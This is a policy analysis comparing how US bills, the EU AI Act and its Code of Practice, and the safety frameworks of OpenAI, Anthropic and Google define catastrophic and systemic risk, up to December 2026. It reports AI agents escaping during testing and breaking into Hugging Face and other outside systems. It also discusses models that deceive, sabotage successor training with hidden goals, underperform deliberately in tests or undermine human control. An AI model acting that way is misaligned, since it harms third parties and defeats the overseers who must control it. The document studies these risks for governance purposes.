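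The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a chance of harm. A model on sale today that could help a future attacker arguably poses a present risk already. On that reading, every catastrophic risk would be imminent, and the word would not separate, as it should, a model that is about to cause a disaster from one that might cause one someday. The Secretary could then act against any model that met California's definition. Judges would probably demand more, because they generally try to give each word some effect, but the drafters could have settled the point by requiring that the harm, rather than the risk, be imminent.

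The definition also restrains the government. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), federal actors, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency procedure. An administration that wanted to restrict a model over some other danger would not have to follow that procedure, but it would need other legal authority.

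The definition would also matter to licensed verifiers, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over losses that result when a catastrophic risk comes true. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. If a verifier carelessly approved a model's safeguards and an attacker then used the model to kill 60 people, the families could not sue the verifier for negligence. If the same attack had killed 40 people and injured nobody else, it would not have been a catastrophe, and the immunity would probably not apply. The victims of the smaller attack would then have more rights against the verifier.

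The federal definition also affects what states may do, and a narrower one would leave them more room. The July text would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reporting. A state could still require a developer to publish its research on accumulative harm, because that falls outside the federal definition.

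### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither federal proposal has become law. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. He was responding to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Senate Republicans that month blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Great American AI Act seems to have gone no further than its discussion draft.

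The sponsors are still rewriting the FRONTIER Act. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still unreleased, so it is unclear whether the definition of catastrophic risk has changed. Under the outline, a state could presumably lower the threshold to 10 deaths, but raising it to 5,000 would have no effect because the federal rule would still apply.

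Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the new majority will do about AI, and that states may move faster.

### Anthropic's second test

In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal for federal legislation. It keeps SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but singles out four risks because they are severe and hard to reverse. One is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

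Automated research fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk badly. A company that tells its model to design a better model hasn't made a weapon or committed a crime, and the model is following its developer's instructions. The worry is that each generation might arrive before anyone has properly checked the last, after which a mistake could be very hard to correct. That irreversibility, rather than the casualty count, explains why automated research belongs on the list. But irreversibility is used here to choose priorities. If the resulting law attached its duties only to risks that meet SB 53's definition, a developer could argue that well-supervised research automation triggered none of them.

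Anthropic's later draft bill, the one that lets a judge block a model, again uses the casualty and damage figures. But in his November 2026 outline for legislation, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, alongside a government power to block risky training. The wait depends on how much stronger the model is, so nobody would have to forecast deaths or property damage to apply it. It therefore suits automated research better than a harm threshold does.

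### One definition or several?

A shared definition lets a developer write one assessment of catastrophic risk and use most of it in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois also lets a company comply by following a federal law that treats catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, which would be much harder to arrange if the two governments defined the term differently. If a court in one state decided whether 40 related break-ins were a "single incident", judges elsewhere would have a useful precedent.

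The industry's case for a single national rulebook also rests on savings and the number of state bills. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025. That total is not a good guide to frontier safety laws, because the three states already agree on what a catastrophe is and differ mainly on deadlines, audits and penalties.

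Copying a definition can also copy its mistakes. California's definition omits human-directed cyberattacks, and New York's and Illinois's now do too. Legislators can improve on what they copy, as the FRONTIER Act's cyber weapons clause shows. But the unexplained 50-person figure has also spread, and it could soon help determine when the government may shut down a model and whether bereaved families may sue.

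Congress could also make the harm threshold hard to change. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review the computing-power and company-size thresholds at least every two years, and would let them raise those thresholds by regulation. Officials could not lower them, even though the bill tells them to consider advances in efficiency, which tend to make smaller models more dangerous. They could not change the harm threshold at all. If Congress wants to keep the shared definition, it could at least require the same officials to report regularly on whether 50 people and $1 billion are still the right figures, and why.

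## The European Union's systemic risk: large-scale harm without a number

The closest equivalent to California's "catastrophic risk" in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, defines the term entirely in words, and the Act has no casualty or damage figure for officials to review.

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model's developer through the companies that build products on it to their customers. The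 Act defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and sets no minimum for either.

The definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A chatbot's wrong dosage advice therefore probably poses no systemic risk, even if it kills 80 patients, because far weaker models give it too. The threshold also rises as models improve. Guiding a novice through making a nerve agent may be a high-impact capability today. If most cheap models can do it in 2029, a company could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, although an attack would be as deadly as before. California's drafters blocked a similar argument by specifying that information doesn't count as public just because a rival's chatbot provides it.

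The market clause reflects the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market. Read literally, the clause might exclude an attack that killed 5,000 people in Brazil but didn't affect European trade, whereas SB 53 has no such limit.

In the case of the twenty unconnected poisoners, the EU's clause about scale treats the spread of the harm across many users as a reason to call the risk systemic, while California's single-incident rule excludes the deaths for that same reason.

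### What makes a risk systemic

Companies need more than one sentence of guidance, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to draft a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The code's safety and security chapter covers systemic risk, and the Future of Life Institute reproduces it in *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

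The chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries systemic risk. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it or use measures other than computing power.

An appendix to the chapter lists the features of a systemic risk. Three "essential" features repeat the Act's definition. Six "contributing" features help a company to judge unclear cases:

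- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Irreversibility therefore counts towards calling a risk systemic, but a risk can be systemic without it. The chapter's version of irreversibility is loose, since a harm qualifies if repairing it takes "extraordinary effort, resources, or time". Both human extinction and a radiological bomb that closed a port for ten years would qualify. The appendix doesn't weight the features, so a company might have to decide for itself whether a computer worm that engineers can remove in a month deserves more attention than a gradual loss of democratic control that nobody can undo.

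### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks and can't use those features to rule them out. These risks overlap with California's pathways but are broader.

The first covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents". Accidents include the escape of a virus from a laboratory after a model helped researchers build it for a vaccine, a case that SB 53 probably excludes. The chapter's test is whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage they could do, and the model's help doesn't have to be expert-level.

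Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter's list of possible causes includes deception, power-seeking and a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models". Anthropic singled out automated AI research in its proposal, but it fits California's definition badly. It clearly belongs under loss of control, which doesn't require a forecast of 50 casualties.

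Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model enables. The human-directed attack on a power company, which SB 53 leaves out, would count.

Harmful manipulation has no American counterpart. The chapter defines it as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. If a foreign government used a model to hold a million private conversations with voters, each tailored to the voter's fears, and turned a close election, nobody would be hurt and no property would be lost, so the campaign would meet neither of California's harm thresholds. The EU code requires developers to assess this risk before release. The definition also covers a model that deceives one person whose decisions matter enough, such as a finance minister.

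### Risks the company must find for itself

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They start from the Act's five types of harm and draw on a list of examples that includes risks to democratic processes, non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and economic security, and "concentration of power". No American text in the last section mentions any of these. The bloodless handover of government to AI systems, which SB 53 does not cover, would fall under at least two of these examples and probably under loss of control as well.

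A company has to consider the examples on the list but needn't conclude that any of them is systemic. If a model helps employers screen job applicants and marks down women, the company would put discrimination on its first list, then ask whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Crude screening software has the same fault, so the company could fairly drop discrimination. Election interference would be harder to drop, because it also counts as harmful manipulation.

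In July 2026 the EU addressed one group of the chapter's examples with a ban that doesn't require anyone to decide whether a risk is systemic. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible but the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. It took effect on December 2, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

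The amendment seems to have left the Act's definitions of systemic risk and serious incident unchanged. It dealt mainly with other parts of the Act, such as the rules for high-risk uses of AI.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges each systemic risk acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one beyond what the model can currently do. For biological weapons, a lower tier might be answering textbook questions and a higher one helping a novice to produce a known pathogen. The signatory then leaves a safety margin in case its tests understate what the model can do or its safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and reassess the model, and hold back, restrict or recall it as necessary.

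California's law has no such general rule against proceeding, but under the European rule the company writes the criteria that trigger it. Two developers could therefore set very different tiers for manipulation. One might decide that the risk is unacceptable once its model changes more minds in a controlled trial than a professional campaigner does, and the other only once its model changes ten times as many as the campaigner. Both tiers are measurable, and both may be above what the companies' current models can do. The second company would have to justify its choice, but the chapter contains no figure that would show the choice to be wrong. A company can even give its estimate of the risk as a single word, such as "moderate".

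The EU's lack of a number matters less than it might seem, because SB 53 also leaves companies to choose the capability thresholds at which safeguards begin. This helps explain why OpenAI could write one document for both the EU and Californian rules. California's figures set the size of the disaster from which a company works backwards to those thresholds. A European signatory has to choose both the disaster and the thresholds, although the code specifies the kind of disaster for the four specified risks.

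The EU guards against lax criteria mainly through a regulator that can question them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives much more information than Californian officials do. Each signatory must give it an unredacted framework and a report on each model. In the report, the signatory must justify its decision to proceed, state what would make that justification fail, and include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test.

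The wording widens the range of harms that companies must consider, but how much it protects people depends on how well the AI Office can challenge the companies. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chapter's chairs had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit. With so few people to check the reports, vague criteria are likely to favour the companies.

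### Serious incidents, starting from one death

The Act defines harm that has already happened separately and much more broadly. A "serious incident" occurs when something goes wrong with an AI system and causes, even indirectly, at least one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
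- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code sets deadlines for these reports, counted from the day a signatory learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Malware written by a model destroys a city's transformers |
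| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | A model copies its own weights to an outside server |
| Death | 10 days | A diabetic user dies after a model advises stopping insulin |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | A model rejects job applicants because of their religion |

The company must update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days.

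Neither of the two European definitions, systemic risk and serious incident, fully contains the other. The fatal dosage advice probably isn't a systemic risk, but a single death from it would be a serious incident. This is sensible because a pattern of small reports can reveal a danger that nobody thought to assess. California would not require a report even after 80 such deaths.

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague and that industry has criticised them widely. "Irreversible" is the most awkward. If a cyberattack blacked out Portugal for five days before engineers restored the power, the disruption would be serious, but a company could argue that it was plainly reversible. A company also has only two days to judge whether the damage is permanent. The code lets a company report on a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the disruption,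 but gives no guidance for a company that only suspects the disruption can't be undone.

The clause on fundamental rights has the opposite problem, because it contains no word like "serious". Read literally, it makes one unlawfully rejected job application as reportable as a death. The word "indirectly" broadens the definition further. More than a billion people use AI, and some of them will die after following a model's advice on medicines, wild mushrooms or hiking in the mountains. A developer that took the definition at face value might have to report constantly, so developers have good reason to read it narrowly.

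The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches also has a weak legal basis. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches, and under the code's glossary that definition prevails over any competing reading. If spies copied a model's weights and nobody was physically harmed, a company could argue that no serious incident had occurred and that the deadline never began. The AI Office would have a strong argument that stealing weights seriously harms property, but it wouldn't be certain to win.

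A parallel reporting duty covers AI systems in high-risk uses. The European Commission has published draft guidance on it, with clearer definitions and examples. The July amendment postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product, so the guidance will probably have little effect before then.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with sales of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

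On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, thinks such requests are not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

Two cases involving OpenAI soon tested the definition of a serious incident. The company notified the AI Office after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. But the Commission confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no report on a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had alleged that OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said that the agents did harmless tasks and fetched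 public information, and that it couldn't confirm the allegation. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, and notes that the law is unclear about how grave an incident must be to require a report.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI notified the EU of another incident in May, in which its agents took over a German website. According to Euractiv, it did not. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said an incident report had arrived, but the spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report.

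*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Nobody died, so the duty to report depends on finding serious harm to property or one of the other listed harms. An equally alarming escape that caused none of these harms could fall outside the Act's definition, and California has the same gap for near misses.

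In September the Commission took a harder tone. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside organisations during tests, for details of the breaches. According to Bloomberg, the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December that could open that month or in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies.

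The companies' best defence may be the timing of the escapes rather than the size of the harm. Both companies' agents escaped during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. But the Commission told Soares that the systemic-risk duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that there is no consensus on this, because the Act is product legislation written for things being put on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

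The dispute matters because the Act defines systemic risk in terms of the most advanced capabilities, which usually appear first in unreleased models. If the research exemption covers those models, a company could run the world's riskiest model in its own laboratory, and that definition would not apply until the company put the model on sale.

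## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define the harms they guard against

A company can apply its own rules to an unreleased model whether or not the law covers that model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published frontier safety frameworks before California or the EU required them, and have revised them several times since. All three aim to prevent the worst harms AI might cause, but only OpenAI's voluntary framework currently quantifies them.

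### One company, two harm thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own rules for when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. The rules concern "severe harm", which according to a footnote means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. Since "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the threshold in the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for damage.

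OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework reflects its own evolving practice, so the framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. When it published the second document, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It set the voluntary figure high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it relies on other safety measures for smaller harms. OpenAI uses its number mainly to set priorities, while California uses one to decide what its law covers, so a company can reasonably use both.

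Both documents use the phrase "severe harm", but it starts at thousands of casualties in one and includes 51 deaths in the other, so employees need to know which document a speaker means. The 2026 figure also leaves out serious injuries, as other summaries of SB 53 do. But OpenAI introduces the figure with "including", so it can still treat an attack that mostly injures people as covered, and the statute would apply to such an attack anyway.

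OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold than California does, but its threshold is broader in some ways. It counts economic damage of any kind, while California counts only property damage, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If 500 unconnected poisoners each killed ten people with a model's help, the 5,000 deaths would meet the Preparedness Framework's threshold but not California's.

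OpenAI's two frameworks probably also differ in legal force. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and OpenAI says the Frontier Governance Framework meets this requirement. In that document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Its promise to halt development of the most dangerous models is in the Preparedness Framework, so breaking it might not violate SB 53.

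### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI doesn't test for every ability that could lead to severe harm. It tracks a category of capability, which means testing for it before each major release and preparing safeguards, only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
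- **Severe.** At least one plausible scenario reaches the size in the footnote.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Three categories currently pass: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

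OpenAI's "net new" criterion excludes truck bombs, which people could build long before chatbots existed. Its 2021 baseline is sensible because it stays fixed as AI spreads. Under the EU's definition, a danger can stop counting as a systemic risk once cheap models pose it too, but under OpenAI's criterion, help with making a nerve agent still counts as new no matter how many rival chatbots offer it.

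The "measurable" criterion can exclude a very large risk because nobody knows how to test for it. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a list of "research categories", which it studies but doesn't track in the same way. It cited the physical barriers to building a bomb, such as getting fissile material, and said nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. These are fair reasons for not promising a reliable test, but a nuclear explosion in a city could kill far more people than the framework's harm threshold requires, so OpenAI didn't choose its tracked categories by the size of the harm alone. The research list also includes a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and its ability to underperform deliberately in tests.

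The last criterion excludes harm that is both slow and fixable. Suppose AI-written rumours gradually lower vaccination rates, and 20,000 more children die of measles over ten years. That is more than enough deaths to qualify, but the harm would be excluded because it builds slowly and health authorities could respond with campaigns or school requirements. Harm that is either sudden or impossible to remedy meets the criterion. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion in a week would qualify even if engineers repaired everything by the end of the month, and so would a slow harm that nobody could stop. The company therefore has to judge beforehand whether anyone could remedy a slow harm.

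### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category in its first framework and removed it in April 2025. The company argued that persuasion didn't fit its criteria or its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

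OpenAI didn't say which criteria persuasion fails, but the reasons are easy to guess. If a foreign government uses a model to swing an election, there are no direct deaths to count, and voters can choose differently at the next one. The new government might start a war or cancel that next election, which is plausible but hard to measure in a laboratory test.

OpenAI was more lenient with AI self-improvement, which it made a separate category in the same revision. It described the risk as a "hard-to-track" acceleration of AI progress with severe consequences that are hard to predict. That description is hard to reconcile with the "measurable" criterion, and nobody can estimate a death toll for the risk either. OpenAI can at least measure the speed of its own research, but it has no comparable measure of how far a chatbot changes a country's politics. Even so, the comparison suggests that the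 criteria left much room for judgement.

Fortune (2025) reported that several safety experts praised the 2025 revision's clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns. It also noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under the new version, OpenAI can release a model that reaches a dangerous level if its safeguards are good enough.

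Manipulation returned in the May 2026 document because the EU's Code of Practice lists it among the risks that every signatory must assess. The document has three tiers of capability for each of the other risks on the EU's list, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. Monitoring may work better, but the approach is hard to reconcile with the code, which calls for measurable tiers.

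### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for each tracked category. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of an entirely new route. It then needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

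In August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). On September 1 it confirmed the designation, the first of its kind, in *Path to Astra*. It based the decision on Astra's ability, with the right tools, to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Critical threshold doesn't require an estimate of deaths or financial losses.

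One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during a test without close monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also made close monitoring, which uses roughly 20% extra computing, mandatory for its most capable training runs.

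OpenAI also announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to December 2023, because the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite after finding signs that Astra might already have reached that level. It doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December, so the definition of severe harm as thousands of casualties still stands but may change.

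### Anthropic drops the figure

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, much as OpenAI later did. The policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of model capability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of "catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

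Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. A footnote in the July 2026 version defines "catastrophic risk" as risks of the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The footnote includes no numerical threshold, and Anthropic addresses SB 53's thresholds in a separate compliance document.

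Taken literally, this definition sets a far higher bar than the 2023 policy. If an engineered virus killed 3,000 people in one city before doctors contained it, the toll would match the old figure, but the outbreak would threaten neither humanity's existence nor the global system. The newer policy's capability thresholds don't follow the footnote closely, though. The first concerns a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A chemical attack by a few graduates could be horrific without destabilising the world. Anthropic presumably means something milder by "catastrophic" here, so the footnote is a loose guide to what the company checks.

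A cyberattack that closed banks across three continents for a month would surely destabilise global systems, yet none of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy deals with cyberattacks. The ability that led OpenAI to pause training on Astra therefore has no threshold of its own there. Anthropic must still cover SB 53's cyberattack pathway, but can do so in its compliance document.

One of the four thresholds, on novel chemical and biological weapons, does specify a scale of harm. The February text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required potential damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold in May, and it now covers weapons whose consequences could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. That looks like a much lower threshold, since COVID-19 killed millions of people but didn't come close to ending civilisation.

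Anthropic also changed the ability the threshold describes. In February a model had to give significant help to a threat actor such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Now it has to replace scarce expertise, so that a team with millions of dollars could do without one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. A model that halved such a team's working time might have met the first description but not the second. Because the harm standard became less demanding while the ability standard arguably became more demanding, it isn't obvious whether more or fewer models would cross the new threshold.

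### Sabotage that hurts nobody at the time

Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that have a moderate capacity to act independently and covertly. Such a system crosses the threshold if its sabotage could plausibly cause "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", even if it does no immediate harm.

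Suppose a company uses a model to prepare training data for its successor, and the model slips in examples that give the successor a hidden goal. Nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, but the chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The sabotage has added about 7 million expected deaths. SB 53 comes closest to covering this case because it requires developers to report a model that deceives them in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but they can only report deception they discover.

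Here, the increase in the odds of catastrophe must be irreversible, but the catastrophe itself may never happen. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage. Engineers who discover tampered data can discard it and retrain the successor, which brings the odds back down. A company can therefore test for this condition by checking whether a model can tamper with its work without reviewers catching it. The condition would be of little use in a duty to report incidents, because most of the acts that qualify are ones nobody has seen.

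Anthropic's threshold for "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" depends on what a system could do if something directed it towards sabotage, so even an entirely well-behaved model with enough access would cross it. The name Anthropic used in February, "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", was more apt, because the current one suggests that the model must already have bad goals.

Crossing a threshold matters less in Anthropic's policy than it did in 2023. The company now describes its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk in reports it publishes every three to six months. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems won't commit such sabotage. But it won't bind itself unconditionally to its industry-wide recommendations, because it thinks the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused alone.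 It promises to delay development and deployment in some situations, for example if it has a model capable of automating AI research, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained.

### Thresholds for automated research

Automated AI research is the fourth item on Anthropic's list, and all three companies have a capability threshold for it. They define these thresholds by the speed or cost of research and leave out the harm that automation might lead to.

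Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, a model's effective scale grows 9-fold a year, and doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for 81-fold growth. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a superhuman research agent, or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a leap like the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates and a higher one for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

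These definitions are precise by the standards of the field, but they are hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that its models had reached an earlier version of its research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. It revised the definition in April and again in July, and said that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Even so, the companies can check their pace of work every month, and they could not check a forecast of deaths in this way.

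### Google ranks harms but doesn't define them

The April 2026 version of Google's framework covers risks of "severe" and "significant" harm. It treats significant harm as less serious than severe harm but gives no figure for either. Its glossary explains terms such as "safety case" and "alert threshold" but defines neither "severe" nor "significant."

The ranking matters because Google now has two kinds of capability threshold. A model at a Critical Capability Level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. The April version added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. For weapons, both levels concern attackers with low to medium resources and differ mainly in how much damage could result.

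A model at either level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and Google must judge that risk acceptable before a general release. At the critical level, the company must also write a safety case, an argument showing how it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. How much proof Google needs before it releases a model therefore depends partly on the two undefined words. If a model could help a small group kill 60 people with nerve gas, Google's staff presumably have a view on whether that is severe, but nobody outside the company can check it.

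The lower tier is still an improvement. Previously, the framework had no separate level for a model that made small chemical attacks more likely but not mass-casualty ones. Google could have lowered the threshold for severe harm instead, but then any model that made small attacks more likely would have required a full safety case.

The other tracked level concerns loss of control and does not depend on a casualty forecast. A model reaches it when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. This wording puts the burden of proof on the company, because uncertainty is enough to trigger further assessment.

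Google also keeps manipulation on its list, with a threshold it calls exploratory. A model reaches that threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google says such harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself, so expensive security for the model's weights isn't warranted. OpenAI noticed similar features and stopped tracking the risk. The companies seem to disagree more about what a framework is for than about manipulation. Google doesn't require a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, so it can list a slow danger and ask for lighter precautions.

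However, Google's manipulation threshold depends heavily on the word "severe", which Google does not define. If a model could shift 3% of voters in a close national election, it is unclear whether Google would consider that severe. Google also has no tracked level for manipulation that would cover harm that is only significant.

### From a harm to a biology test

Of the three companies, OpenAI gives the most detail on how it works backwards from a harm to a test, using biological weapons as its example.

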